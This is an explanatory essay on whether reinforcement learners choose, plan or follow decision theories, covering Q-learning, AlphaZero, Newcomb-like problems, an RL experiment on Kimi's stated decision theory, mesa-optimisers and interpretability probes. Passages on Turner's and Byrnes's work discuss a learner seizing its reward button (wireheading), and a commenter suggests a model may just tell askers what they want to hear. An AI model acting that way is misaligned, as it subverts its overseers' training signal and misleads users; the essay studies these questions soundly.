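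MuZero, from 2019, searches in much the same way but learns its model. DeepMind trained this model to predict rewards, evaluations and good moves, but didn't require it to reproduce the board. The model represents the position after a move as a list of numbers that only have to be useful for those predictions. MuZero still seems to predict effects, and not only their value, because it predicts a sequence of situations, each of which depends on the previous one and the next move. But its training doesn't force the situation it predicts behind the left door to match the one it would represent when standing in room A. What it learns inside room A may therefore not change its score for going left, so it could fail the revaluation test even though it searches every time it acts.

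The table applies the choice criterion to what each program does at the moment of action.

| Learner | Represents options | Predicts effects | Scores options | Acts on the best score | After room A drops to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | yes | no | no | no | keeps going left |
| Q-learning | yes | no | yes | yes | goes left twice more |
| Successor representation | yes | only the total visits to each state | yes | yes | goes right |
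| Dyna | yes | earlier, in simulation | yes | yes | goes right after two simulated trips |
| R-Max | yes | yes | yes | yes | goes right |
| AlphaZero's search | yes | yes | yes | nearly always | goes right if the search reaches room A |
| MuZero's search | yes | yes, in its own code | yes | nearly always | depends on its model |

In practice, the line between model-based and model-free learners is blurry. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but not of an agent, so researchers struggle to define either term precisely.

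### Is a stored value a prediction or a record?

The entry most open to dispute is the "no" under "predicts effects" for Q-learning. By definition, Q(left) estimates the reward that will follow if the robot goes left. In the lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada calls such values predictions of the future reward from taking an action. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023), a review of the neuroscience of decisions, similarly treats model-free and model-based methods as two extreme ways of calculating an action's expected reward. If rewards are utilities, Q(left) and Q(right) estimate the two expected utilities in our original formula, and the robot takes the action with the higher estimate. It would be strange to deny that such a robot evaluates its actions.

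Against this, the number is made entirely out of past rewards. If each trip ends at the first reward and the step size is 0.5, then

Q(left) = 0.5 × latest reward + 0.25 × the one before + 0.125 × the one before that + …

apart from a remnant of the starting value. This is a weighted average of what going left has earned, so we could describe the robot as repeating whatever has paid best. Drummond and Niv (2024) give this kind of explanation for habits, which form because the actions have consistently turned out well. They add that habits aren't irrational or blind to circumstances. Someone who walks home out of habit still turns left at the correct crossing.

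The argument from past rewards is weaker than it seems, since a weather forecast is also made from past measurements and is still about tomorrow. Q-values can also differ from anything the learner has actually received. Suppose the left door opens onto a hall that leads to room A, worth 10, and to an empty cupboard. The robot has often started in the hall, so it has learned the value of turning towards room A, but it has never gone through the left door, and Q(left) is 0. When it goes left and enters the hall, Q(left) rises to 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5, because the best action available there is worth 10. A random exploratory move then takes the robot into the cupboard, where it earns nothing. Q(left) is still 5, although the only reward that has followed going left is 0.

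Some learners do keep "a record of past success". Butlin describes one, Monte Carlo control, which follows a fixed policy many times, averages the total reward that came after each action, and then shifts towards the actions with the higher averages. After the trip to the cupboard, it would record 0 for the left door. Q-learning, by contrast, does something more like forecasting.

A forecast of reward is still not enough for the choice criterion, which has separate steps for predicting effects and scoring them. In a Q-learner, one number would have to serve as both prediction and score. The robot has learned that room A is worthless, but nothing in it connects the left door with room A, so it can't use what it has learned until it goes left again. The robot with the typed-in totals had the same fault, but the Q-learner's experience eventually corrects its number. Like any program with only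 a number for each door, the Q-learner chooses by Salamon's definition but not by Drescher's.

If we counted reward as the only effect that matters to the learner, "predicts its effects" would mean only "has a number for how well it will go", and the criterion would lose the distinction that revaluation tests measure.

A Q-learner isn't necessarily habitual, although psychologists and neuroscientists often equate habits with model-free learning and goal-directed action with model-based learning. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues think this mapping needs revision. Habitual and goal-directed behaviour depend on clearly separate brain circuits, whereas the brain's model-free and model-based representations largely overlap. Habits may also rest on simple links between a stimulus and a response, without any expectation of reward. If this view is right, a Q-learner falls between habit and planning,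 because it compares expectations of reward.

### Agents without foresight

Butlin argues that reinforcement learners are agents in a minimal sense, whether or not they plan. He compares DQN with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Both pick the output with the highest number, without much reasoning beforehand. But AlexNet learned from labeled images, and its answer to one image didn't affect which image came next. DQN was never given the correct answer and had to learn to exploit the effect of its outputs on its later inputs, for instance by making a move that scores nothing but makes a high score possible later. For Butlin, a system is an agent if it learned to produce its outputs because of what they contribute over a series of such interactions.

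A program can meet either Butlin's condition or the choice criterion without meeting the other. A traditional chess program predicts and compares the effects of its moves, but Butlin doesn't count a planner as an agent if its programmer supplied the model and it learned nothing. A policy gradient learner may count as an agent although it never compares anything. Whether our own robot counts may depend on its task. If it only picks a door, collects a reward and starts again from the same place, it faces a bandit problem. Butlin says that systems for solving bandit problems are generally not agents, because they don't have to exploit the effects of one output on the next input. Adding a corridor with a turning in it could make the same algorithm an agent.

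Butlin notes that he isn't trying to capture the psychologists' distinction between goal-directed and habitual behaviour, so he can agree that a Q-learner fails the choice criterion. He marks the difference another way in a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), which argues that learners that use a model to search forward are capable of something we may reasonably call action for reasons. This fits the robot well. A planner's reason for going right is that the left door leads to an empty room, and nothing in the Q-learner could be that reason. By contrast, Davoody Beni, who makes counterfactual models essential to agency, would presumably not count the Q-learner as an agent at all.

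Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, go further than Butlin by attributing intent to model-free learners. They compare these learners to System 1, a popular name in psychology for fast, automatic thinking, as opposed to the slow deliberation of System 2. When a model-free learner acts, it just looks up what to do. Ashton and Franklin admit that their position is unintuitive, because we normally expect intent to involve some planning and an idea of what causes what. Their motive is practical, since harms such as deception are defined partly by intent, and a designer who wants to prevent them has to be able to recognise it. On their account, we can identify such a system's intent only by considering the environment it was trained in.

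If we need to know the training environment to say what a lookup was for, then its purpose depends on the system's history rather than on anything the system computes when it acts. A driver who brakes without thinking can still have braked in order to stop. Similarly, we can say that a trained policy braked in order to stop without supposing that it compared stopping with driving on.

Other writers attribute goals only to systems that have models of their environment. The forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* starts from the standard textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto, which links goal-directed behaviour to model-based learning. The post applies this to noughts and crosses, where a player that searches for its moves seems goal-directed, but one that looks up the same moves in a table doesn't.

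A commenter replied that model-free systems can seem goal-directed too, such as AlphaZero without its search, OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, and AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II. Another example was a maze-solver that keeps its right hand on the wall. This always leads to the exit if the maze's walls are all connected, but it's hard to find a model in the rule. The commenter thought systems lie on a smooth spectrum between habit and goal-directedness.

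Much of this disagreement comes from using "goal-directed" in two ways. In the first sense, which is a version of Dennett's intentional stance, a system is goal-directed if we can predict its behaviour in new circumstances from a goal. The wall-follower then qualifies in every maze of the right kind, and AlphaStar may qualify in a vast range of games. In the second sense, the system must work out which action would achieve the goal. The wall-follower never does this, since it would turn right at the last junction even if the exit were visible on the left.

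### The training process and the finished policy

Engineers often train a policy until it is good enough and then stop training. The thing that chooses could be either the training process or the policy itself.

The choice criterion concerns what a system does when it acts, so stopping the learning doesn't settle whether the system chooses. A Q-learner with frozen values would go through the left door for ever, however often it found room A empty. A frozen version of R-Max couldn't learn that the corridor had moved, but it would still choose, because it would look ahead and compare the doors before every trip.

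Accounts of agency based on history give other answers. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but generally not the frozen policy. Butlin rejects a similar view, on which agents are systems that can still learn. He holds that an output is an action if it results from the right kind of learning, so a learner becomes an agent gradually during training and remains one after training ends. On his view, a network trained to imitate DQN by being shown the correct outputs isn't an agent, even if it behaves identically. Butlin also accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human that formed by chance in a swamp wouldn't be an agent at first.

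Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, defends the importance of history by appealing to control. He argues that an agent must own the mechanism that produces its behaviour, and that it comes to own it by acting on the world and learning what succeeds. His example is a simple program that guards a line against an attacker. The attacker displays an arrow before each move, but the program doesn't know at first what the arrows mean. As it learns how they relate to the moves, its designers hand over control to it. This plausibly explains why we credit the program and not the designers with its successes. But the argument is about who owns the mechanism, and a mechanism that belongs entirely to the program may still be a lookup.

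The case that the training process itself chooses a policy is fairly weak. REINFORCE runs its current policy and adjusts it slightly after each reward, without listing other policies or predicting how each would perform. Natural selection similarly changes a species without foresight. An engineer does choose a policy if she trains ten, estimates from trials how each would perform in use, and installs the best one. But then the engineer or the selection software makes the comparison, and the learning rule only supplies the options.

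AlphaZero combines both arrangements. During training, it searches for a move, then adjusts its network so that the network's move probabilities are closer to the search's results. If we remove the search after training, the remaining network resembles the table that a programmer copied from a searching chess program. But the table held only moves that a search had selected, while the network also gives good moves in positions that no search examined. We can't say that something else had already made those choices.

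The training process is clearly separate from the policy it produces only because training stops. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* criticises the field for treating learning as a search that ends when the learner finds a solution, and recommends studying agents that never stop adapting. If a robot updates its policy after every trip, its learning rule and policy are parts of one continuing system. Even so, that system meets the choice criterion only if it predicts the effects of its options.

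### Whether reward is the goal

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that the common claim that a reinforcement learner "tries to maximise reward" confuses what shaped the learner's policy with what the policy aims at. He defines a reward optimiser as a system that reliably prefers reward to completing the task when it can have only one.

In the REINFORCE rule, the reward R appears only as a multiplier in the update. The policy doesn't need to represent reward, and it doesn't calculate how much reward it will get when it acts. Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot led to that behaviour, such as routines for recognising rubbish and picking it up. Even if the robot later works out that the button causes these changes, it has no reason to press the button itself, because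 its training strengthened routines for dealing with rubbish and none for getting the button pressed.

Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that it selects equally for everything that accompanied the reward. If the robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects just as much as getting reward. He adds that evolution selected for leaving descendants, yet it produced people who care about many other things. This shows that selecting for high reward doesn't guarantee a system that seeks reward, but it doesn't show that reward-seeking is unlikely. Turner himself expects some learners to care about reward to some degree.

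Sripada takes the opposite view of reward, that the reward function fixes what the agent seeks for its own sake. An agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes might take the grapes by accident or out of ignorance, but if its value estimates are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it can only take the cheese. He infers that such agents can't be truly responsible for what they do, since they didn't choose their reward function and can't change it by learning.

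Turner and Sripada are mostly describing different agents. Sripada's agent has learned the correct value of every action. Theorems guarantee this for some algorithms, but only if the learner tries everything often enough, and Turner points out that a real learner can't. A person who had to sample every drug to learn its value accurately might well become addicted, but people can avoid that by never starting. A policy trained in only part of its environment may have learned to head for yellow things, and so take a lemon over a white cheese.

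The choice of algorithm also matters here. Turner later limited his essay to model-free policy gradient methods, where his argument is strongest. A Q-learner acts on estimates of reward but has no model of where the reward comes from. R-Max does score outcomes by their reward. It has a table of the reward in each state and plans to collect as much as possible. If it learned that holding down the trainer's button yields a reward of 1,000, it would plan a route to the button before ever pressing it.

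A planner can also score outcomes by something other than the reward signal. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, a post by Steve Byrnes, describes a system with two parts. One part has desires about things in its world model and acts on them. The other keeps adjusting those desires to match the rewards the system receives. Byrnes calls the whole system a reward-maximising agent and the first part a desire-driven agent. If the system goes left because of a desire about room A, the reward explains only how it came to have that desire.

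## Which decision theory does a trained learner follow?

The learners in the last section got their rewards from rooms and board games, where the three decision theories recommend the same actions. The theories recommend different actions in Newcomb's problem. There, an agent can take either the opaque box B alone or both B and a second box containing $1,000, and B contains $1,000,000 only if a predictor expected the agent to take B alone. A Q-learner has no causal graph and doesn't compute what its action is evidence for. It keeps one number for taking one box and another for taking both, and moves each number towards the rewards it receives for that choice. We can still run it on the problem many thousands of times and see which theory's recommendation it ends up following.

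### Two kinds of predictor

Suppose the learner draws its action at random each round, and takes one box with probability p. A policy predictor knows p but can't foresee the draw, so she fills box B with probability p. The average rewards are then

- one box: 1,000,000p
- both boxes: 1,000,000p + 1,000

At any given p, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more than taking one, so a learner with accurate estimates shifts towards taking both. This lowers p, which reduces the expected payoff of each action. The learner's average earnings fall from $900,100 a round at p = 0.9 to $1,000 at p = 0.

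An action predictor predicts the draw itself. Taking one box now earns $1,000,000 and taking both earns $1,000, so the same learner, with the same update rule, learns to take one box. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the two stored numbers settle near 990,000 and 11,000, the expected values we calculated earlier using EDT.

The learner follows the same theory in both cases, estimating the average reward for each action from the rounds in which it took that action. The action is evidence about what is in box B with an action predictor, but not with a policy predictor once p is fixed, because the action is then drawn independently of the box's contents. An EDT agent that knew its own p would therefore also take both boxes from a policy predictor. So the learner's choice to take both boxes in that case is consistent with both CDT and EDT, while its choice to take one box from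 an action predictor is inconsistent with CDT.

Policy gradient methods drift in the same way. On average, REINFORCE changes the learner's preference for one box in proportion to

p(1 − p) × (value of one box − value of both boxes) = −1,000 × p(1 − p)

This is negative for every p between 0 and 1. Yet the learner's average reward, 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), rises by $9,990 for each percentage point added to p. The update doesn't reflect this increase because it compares actions drawn from one policy, and the predictor treats all those actions alike.

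The drift can be slow. If p stays near 0.5, the reward often changes by a million dollars from one round to the next, so the learner needs about 500,000 tries of each action before the standard error of the comparison shrinks to the $1,000 at stake. The drift can also reverse for a while. After a learner switches abruptly to taking both boxes, the predictor starts leaving box B empty, and the stored value of taking both collapses. The learner may then switch back, because it hasn't tried taking one box since the switch and the stored value of that action is still high.

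### Policies a learner can settle on

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) works out what happens in general when the environment responds to a learner's policy as well as to its actions. In its everyday example, a self-driving car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning, and other drivers can't tell which. The careful days will probably look better, since they have fewer accidents. But once drivers know that cars of this type are always careful, they cut in front of them, and the careful style loses some of its advantage. People have reportedly bullied timid self-driving cars in this way.

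A policy is ratifiable if it takes only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. The main theorem applies to model-free learners that store action values and meet two conditions. In the long run, the learner must almost always take an action with the highest stored value, and if its policy converges, its stored values must become accurate for that policy. Such a learner can converge only to a policy that is ratifiable, at least in the states it keeps visiting. Q-learning meets the second condition if it keeps its values in a table, never stops exploring and uses suitable step sizes, and if small changes in the policy make only small changes to the environment.

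The proof is by contradiction. If the learner settled on a policy that sometimes took an inferior action, its stored values would eventually show that the action was inferior, and the learner would stop taking it. If the policy neglected a better action, the learner would discover this through exploration and change its policy.

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, a full box B is worth 10 and the other box is worth 5. A policy that takes only box B with probability p earns 5 + 5p on average, so the best policy is always to take only box B, which earns 10. But for any p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking only box B, so the only ratifiable policy is always to take both, which earns 5. A learner that meets the conditions can't settle on the best policy.

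A learner that stops exploring has more freedom. It only needs the actions it actually takes to be equally good, and a policy that always takes the same action passes trivially. Such a learner could settle on one box because it gave up on the alternative too early. Even this doesn't help in another of Bell and colleagues' examples. There are two actions, and the environment penalises an agent for favouring either. If π is the probability of the first action, the average rewards are

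- first action: 1 − 100(π − 0.5)²
- second action: −100(π − 0.5)²

The best policy is π = 0.505, which gives a reward of about 0.5. But the first action always gives 1 more than the second, which pushes a learner that mixes them towards the first. If it keeps exploring, it can settle only at π = 1, where its reward is −24.

Ratifiable policies are sometimes the best ones. In Death in Damascus, a problem from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Death has predicted which of two cities you will be in and is waiting there. If Death knows only your probabilities, the best policy is to pick each city half the time, and this is also the only ratifiable policy. But some learners cannot reach it. An epsilon-greedy learner takes the action with the highest stored value, except when it occasionally explores at random. As its exploration dies away, it can never mix evenly between the cities,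 and its policy never settles.

A softmax learner can mix, because it gives each action a probability that rises smoothly with that action's stored value. The temperature controls how strongly the learner favours higher values, and the learner lowers it over time. Bell and colleagues tested softmax learners on a variant of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5, meeting him in Damascus is worth 0, and escaping is worth 10. If you go to Aleppo with probability q, then Aleppo earns 10 − 5q on average and Damascus earns 10q. These are equal at q = 2/3, which is both the only ratifiable policy and the best one. Over at least 20,000 simulated runs for each cooling speed, the learners reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

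Slow cooling isn't always enough for a learner to settle on a ratifiable policy. Every environment that responds smoothly to the policy has at least one ratifiable policy, but Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem with only one, where updates near it push a softmax learner further away on average. They proved that the learner's policy almost surely never settles. They suspect, but did not prove, that the same is true of a simpler game, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. In five simulated runs of this game, epsilon-greedy learners kept moving from one favourite action to the next, and stayed with each for longer and longer.

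So even in these environments, it is too simple to say that the learner ends up following CDT. The theorem limits where a learner can stop but doesn't guarantee that it will stop, and it allows several stopping places. Suppose two copies of a policy each earn 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if their choices differ. Always choosing b is then ratifiable, as is always choosing a, because a copy that switched alone would earn nothing. Like CDT, the theorem compares what each action would earn while the policy, and so the prediction, stays the same.

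### Scoring actions or whole policies

A learner could avoid the drift by scoring policies instead of actions. Suppose it plays many rounds against the policy predictor with p = 0.9, then equally many with p = 0.1, and keeps the value with the higher average payoff. The averages are $900,100 and $100,900, so it keeps p = 0.9. If it goes on to test higher values of p in the same way, it ends up nearly always taking one box.

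Selection among finished policies works the same way. In the last section, an engineer trained ten policies and installed the best one. If she did this with ten learners that faced the policy predictor, she would install the one that still took one box most often, although each learner's own updates had been pushing it towards taking both.

Oesterheld (2018) calls the general claim in his title, *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, trivial to prove. The average reward that has followed a choice estimates the reward one should expect on learning that one has made that choice again, and EDT's rule is to take the choice with the highest such expectation. This seems to contradict the theorem about ratifiable policies, which favours two-boxing, but the learners differ. Bell and colleagues explain that earlier work of this kind usually has the learner assign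 values to the very thing it chooses, such as a policy, whereas their own learners follow policies but assign values to actions. The predictor responds to the policy, so a learner that assigns values only to actions never measures the reward its policy brings.

The same question arises for agents that plan ahead. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) extends both theories from single choices to sequences of actions and observations. EDT has two sequential versions, because the agent can treat either its next action or its whole future policy as evidence. CDT has only one, because an agent that reasons by intervention never treats its own choices as evidence.

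They illustrate the split with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. An agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten, which is pleasant to pet. An agent that treats its whole policy as evidence notices that it would refuse to pet the kitten, concludes that it is probably healthy, and skips the doctor. An agent that treats only its next action as evidence sees the doctor and later leaves the kitten alone. The CDT agent sees the doctor and pets the kitten.

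CDT can also recommend one box if the agent gets to act early enough. In another example, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that will fine it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A CDT agent signs if the predictor hasn't yet made her prediction, because signing can still influence what she predicts. After that, one box is better by CDT's own standard, and the agent ends up with about $700,000. The EDT agents don't need the contract, since they would take one box anyway. So we can't identify an agent's theory just by watching which boxes it takes. We also need to know what it could do beforehand. (Everitt and colleagues gave their agents a model of the environment and a decision rule, so the results concern what the theories recommend, not what a learner would pick up.)

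### When an overseer decides the reward

So far the reward has been the money itself. Many systems instead get their reward from a person or program that judges what they did, and this overseer may have to estimate how well things went. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, points out that this set-up involves two decision theories, one that the agent uses to find the action with the highest expected reward and one that the overseer uses to calculate the reward.

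Whether the agent's decision theory determines its behaviour depends on what the overseer looks at. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 90 per cent of the time. If the overseer counts the money before giving the reward, the reward reflects the money and the agent's choice depends on its own theory. An EDT agent takes one box and a CDT agent takes both.

Now suppose the money goes into a hidden investment, and the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. An overseer who uses EDT gives

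- one box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000
- both boxes: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

An overseer who uses CDT and thinks box B is equally likely to be full or empty gives a reward of 500,000 for taking one box and 501,000 for taking both. The reward depends only on the action, and the action causes it, so CDT and EDT agents agree about how to get the most reward. Agents of either kind take one box when the overseer uses EDT and two when the overseer uses CDT.

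Once the agent has taken one box, an overseer who believes in CDT agrees that box B was probably full, and that 900,000 is the most accurate estimate of what the agent gained. But if she rewards the agent accurately, she teaches it to take one box, which she considers a mistake. To teach it to take both, she has to give rewards she believes are inaccurate.

Oesterheld assumes that the agent already has a model of the world and doesn't consider learning. But his second case, where the reward depends only on the action, extends easily to learners. Even a Q-learner then comes to do what the overseer's theory recommends, and it needs no theory of its own because the rewards already reflect the overseer's. Real overseers often look at both the action and its results, and Oesterheld's analysis of the two extremes doesn't settle those cases.

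### A language model trained against its copies

We can also ask a language model which decision theory it prefers. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026) reported an experiment on whether training a model's choices changes its stated views. The model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6.

The experimenters wrote 32 prompts, each describing a game between Kimi and another copy of itself that reads the same prompt. In one, two boats share a lake, and each captain either limits the catch or takes everything. In another, each copy writes down a number, and the pay depends on whether the numbers are prime. The payoffs always had this form:

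| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Kimi defects | 2 (10 in some games) | 0 |

At each step of training, Kimi answered every prompt 16 times. The experimenters graded each answer by the points it would earn on average against the other 15, then reinforced it according to how far its grade was above or below the group's average. Suppose 90 per cent of the answers cooperate. With a large group, the average grades are

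- cooperate: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8
- defect: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8

so training makes defection more common, even though a group that always defects earns 0 and a group that always cooperates earns 1 each. This is the policy predictor again, with the rest of the group in her place. Training ran for 70 steps, until Kimi's behaviour stopped changing. In a sample answer from the first step, Kimi reasons that its copy will do whatever it does, and cooperates. In an answer to the same prompt from the last step, it reasons that defecting pays more whatever the copy does, and defects.

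Defection was expected, and commenters on the post pointed out that standard methods such as REINFORCE would have produced it too. The change in Kimi's answers about decision theory was less expected. The experimenters asked it 1,000 times to name the correct theory, and it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as before training.

They also used 130 questions from a benchmark of attitudes to decision theory. Twenty-four answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. Only three of the 24 were on abstract questions, as were both answers that moved towards EDT. Most of the shift on the benchmark was therefore in what Kimi said about particular cases, such as those involving predictors or games with several players. The evidence for a change in its abstract views comes mainly from the question about its favourite theory.

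Kimi's new opinion also depended on the wording of the question. Before training, it never said that cooperating with a twin was irrational, and afterwards it said so in 18 of 20 tries. But when asked whether LessWrong, a forum whose members mostly favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in this game, it said no in all 20 tries, as it had before training. A person who gave both answers would be contradicting themselves or would not have thought the matter through. One commenter doubted that a model has a single preference to discover, since its answers may just match what the person asking seems to want to hear.

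The experimenters checked a few other explanations and found that Kimi hadn't become generally hostile to LessWrong and still answered nearly 90 per cent of the benchmark's factual and reasoning questions correctly. But the main comparison is between Kimi before and after training. Training a second copy for as long on games that rewarded something else would show how much of the change came from learning to defect and how much from training on unusual games. The experimenters describe their result as a demonstration that the effect is possible. They chose a set-up that would make the effect easy to observe, and don't know how large it would be when commercial models are trained.

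There is also a question about whether defecting amounts to following CDT. The post notes in a footnote that EDT's advice depends on how much the agent knows about itself. Suppose Kimi is certain that it either always cooperates or always defects, but doesn't know which. Cooperating then shows that its copy cooperates too, so EDT recommends it. Now suppose Kimi considers every cooperation rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. If it cooperates, it should expect its copy to cooperate with a probability of 2/3, and if it defects, with a probability of 1/3. With the lower payoff for defecting alone, the expected values are

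- cooperate: 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3
- defect: 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0 = 2/3

and EDT recommends defecting. So Kimi could have learned to defect by learning CDT, by learning more about itself, or by learning to defect in games like these.

Training would favour cooperation if the trainers rewarded each copy with the pair's total points instead of its own. Against a copy that cooperates with probability q, cooperating would then earn 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q, and defecting would earn q. A CDT agent would also cooperate for that reward, so a model trained this way could cooperate and still follow CDT.

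### What would tell the theories apart

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) provides a way to say what two theories disagree about when their advice is the same. An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem has variables for the decision, the prediction and the payoff. A mechanised graph adds a variable for the mechanism behind each of these, as in Kenton and colleagues' test for agents. An arrow runs from the agent's decision rule to the predictor's method, because the predictor bases her prediction on what the agent is like.

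In this graph, EDT conditions on the decision, CDT sets the decision, and FDT sets the rule that produces it. Under EDT, the decision is evidence about the rule, and therefore about the prediction. Setting the decision, as CDT does, removes the link between the decision and the rule, so the decision is no longer evidence about the prediction. Under FDT, changing the rule changes both the decision and the prediction.

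The graph also explains why our learner treated the two predictors differently. While the learner compares actions, its rule stays roughly fixed at some p. A policy predictor responds only to the rule, so with the rule fixed, conditioning on the action and setting the action give the same answer. An action predictor also has information about the draw, so the action is evidence about box B even with the rule fixed.

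MacDermott and colleagues add another distinction for agents that observe something before they act. An agent using an updateful theory takes the observation into account when it scores its options, while one using an updateless theory picks the rule that would have been best before the observation. The researchers test this distinction with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills box B if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. Combining this distinction with the earlier one gives six theories.

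| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

Updateless CDT still defects against a twin because it considers only what its choice physically causes. The table also shows that these problems can't distinguish EDT from updateful FDT, or updateless EDT from FDT, since the theories in each pair agree on all three. An experimenter who saw a system take one box, then both, then cooperate could rule out four of the theories but couldn't tell which of the other two it followed.

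An agent also needs different information to follow each theory. For EDT, it can learn what it needs by watching similar agents choose. For CDT, it needs something like a randomised trial, in which an outsider assigns the actions and the predictor can't foresee the assignment. For FDT, it needs to know the logical dependencies, which, as we saw, nobody yet knows how to discover. A learner that seems to follow FDT must therefore have acquired its behaviour another way, for instance because somebody selected it for its overall results.

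### Following a theory without containing one

If a programmer writes an agent that sets its action, cuts the arrow and compares the results, we can say that it follows CDT and point to the lines of code. Nobody wrote such lines for the Q-learner. Its updates lead it to take both boxes from a policy predictor, but they could lead it to choose differently if we changed the predictor, the exploration or what the learner scores. When we say that it follows CDT, we are describing the outcome of a particular kind of training in a particular kind of environment.

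The finished policy might still contain a procedure that amounts to CDT, and two changes would help us find out. First, we could stop training a system that has learned to take both boxes when facing a policy predictor, and tell it that taking both now costs $2,000. A CDT agent would switch to one box at once, but a frozen table of action values would keep taking both because it can't use the information. Next, we could remove the charge and tell the system that the predictor now foresees each action the system draws from its policy. An EDT agent that had been taking both boxes because it knew its own policy would switch to one box, while a CDT agent would still take both.

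A system that responded to the charge but not to the new predictor would be behaving as CDT requires in circumstances it wasn't trained for. A stored rule about charges could produce the same pattern, so the experimenter would have to vary the amounts and the stories, as with the rats and the burned rooms. This is easy with a language model, because each new version of the problem is just another prompt. The experimenter should record which boxes the model takes as well as its stated preference between theories, since Kimi's answers show how easily a stated preference shifts with the wording of the question.

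## Do neural networks and language models learn to weigh options?

When the two-door robot learned by REINFORCE, it had one adjustable number for each door and nowhere to store what lay behind them. A neural network can have millions of adjustable numbers, and REINFORCE shifts them to make rewarded actions more likely. If a network gets more reward by predicting the effects of its actions, training may gradually build a planner inside it that no programmer wrote. So we can't tell from the training algorithm alone whether the trained network meets the choice criterion. We can't tell from the theorems about world models either, because they show only that an observer could extract a model from a policy.

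### Optimisers that nobody programmed

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. A learning algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for network parameters that do well in training. The network it produces may also be an optimiser, in which case they call it a mesa-optimiser.

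"Risks from Learned Optimization" classifies a system as an optimizer by its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because somebody searched for a design that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. A trained network might likewise be only the product of a search, or it might carry out a search itself. The paper mentions TreeQN, a Q-learner whose designers built a search through predicted situations into the network that computes its action values. A sufficiently flexible network might learn to do something similar without the designers' help, and it would then predict the effects of its actions even though ordinary Q-learning doesn't.

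The definition is slightly wider than the choice criterion. A program that looks for a factor of 391 by trying one candidate after another is an optimiser, but, like the sorting program, it doesn't compare the actions it could take.

### Reading a plan and changing it

For each input, a trained network computes a long series of unlabelled numbers, called activations, so researchers can't look for a variable called `options`. To find out what the activations represent, they often train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. If a probe can predict which room a robot will end up in from the network's activations at the start, those activations contain information about the destination.

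The network may not use that information, though. Suppose our calculating robot has a lamp on its back that lights up whenever the left door has the higher score. The lamp predicts the robot's route perfectly, but removing it would not change where the robot goes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its outputs far in advance, even though there is nothing to plan.

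To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the action changes. In steering, they add the pattern of activations that stands for "room B" while the robot is heading for room A. In activation patching, they copy in activations from a run on a different input. In Pearl's notation, researchers learn about P(action | activation) from a probe and about P(action | do(activation)) from an intervention. A good experiment also needs a control, because a large enough disturbance will change what almost any network does.

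### A network that plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues used a model-free method to train a network on this game. The network's three layers run three times before each move. It rivalled programs that search with an explicit model, and it did better when it had more time. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that showing the network the opening position ten times before it moved improved its solve rate by 4.7 per cent. The improvement looked like planning, but extra time might also help a network that had only learned a large collection of rules.

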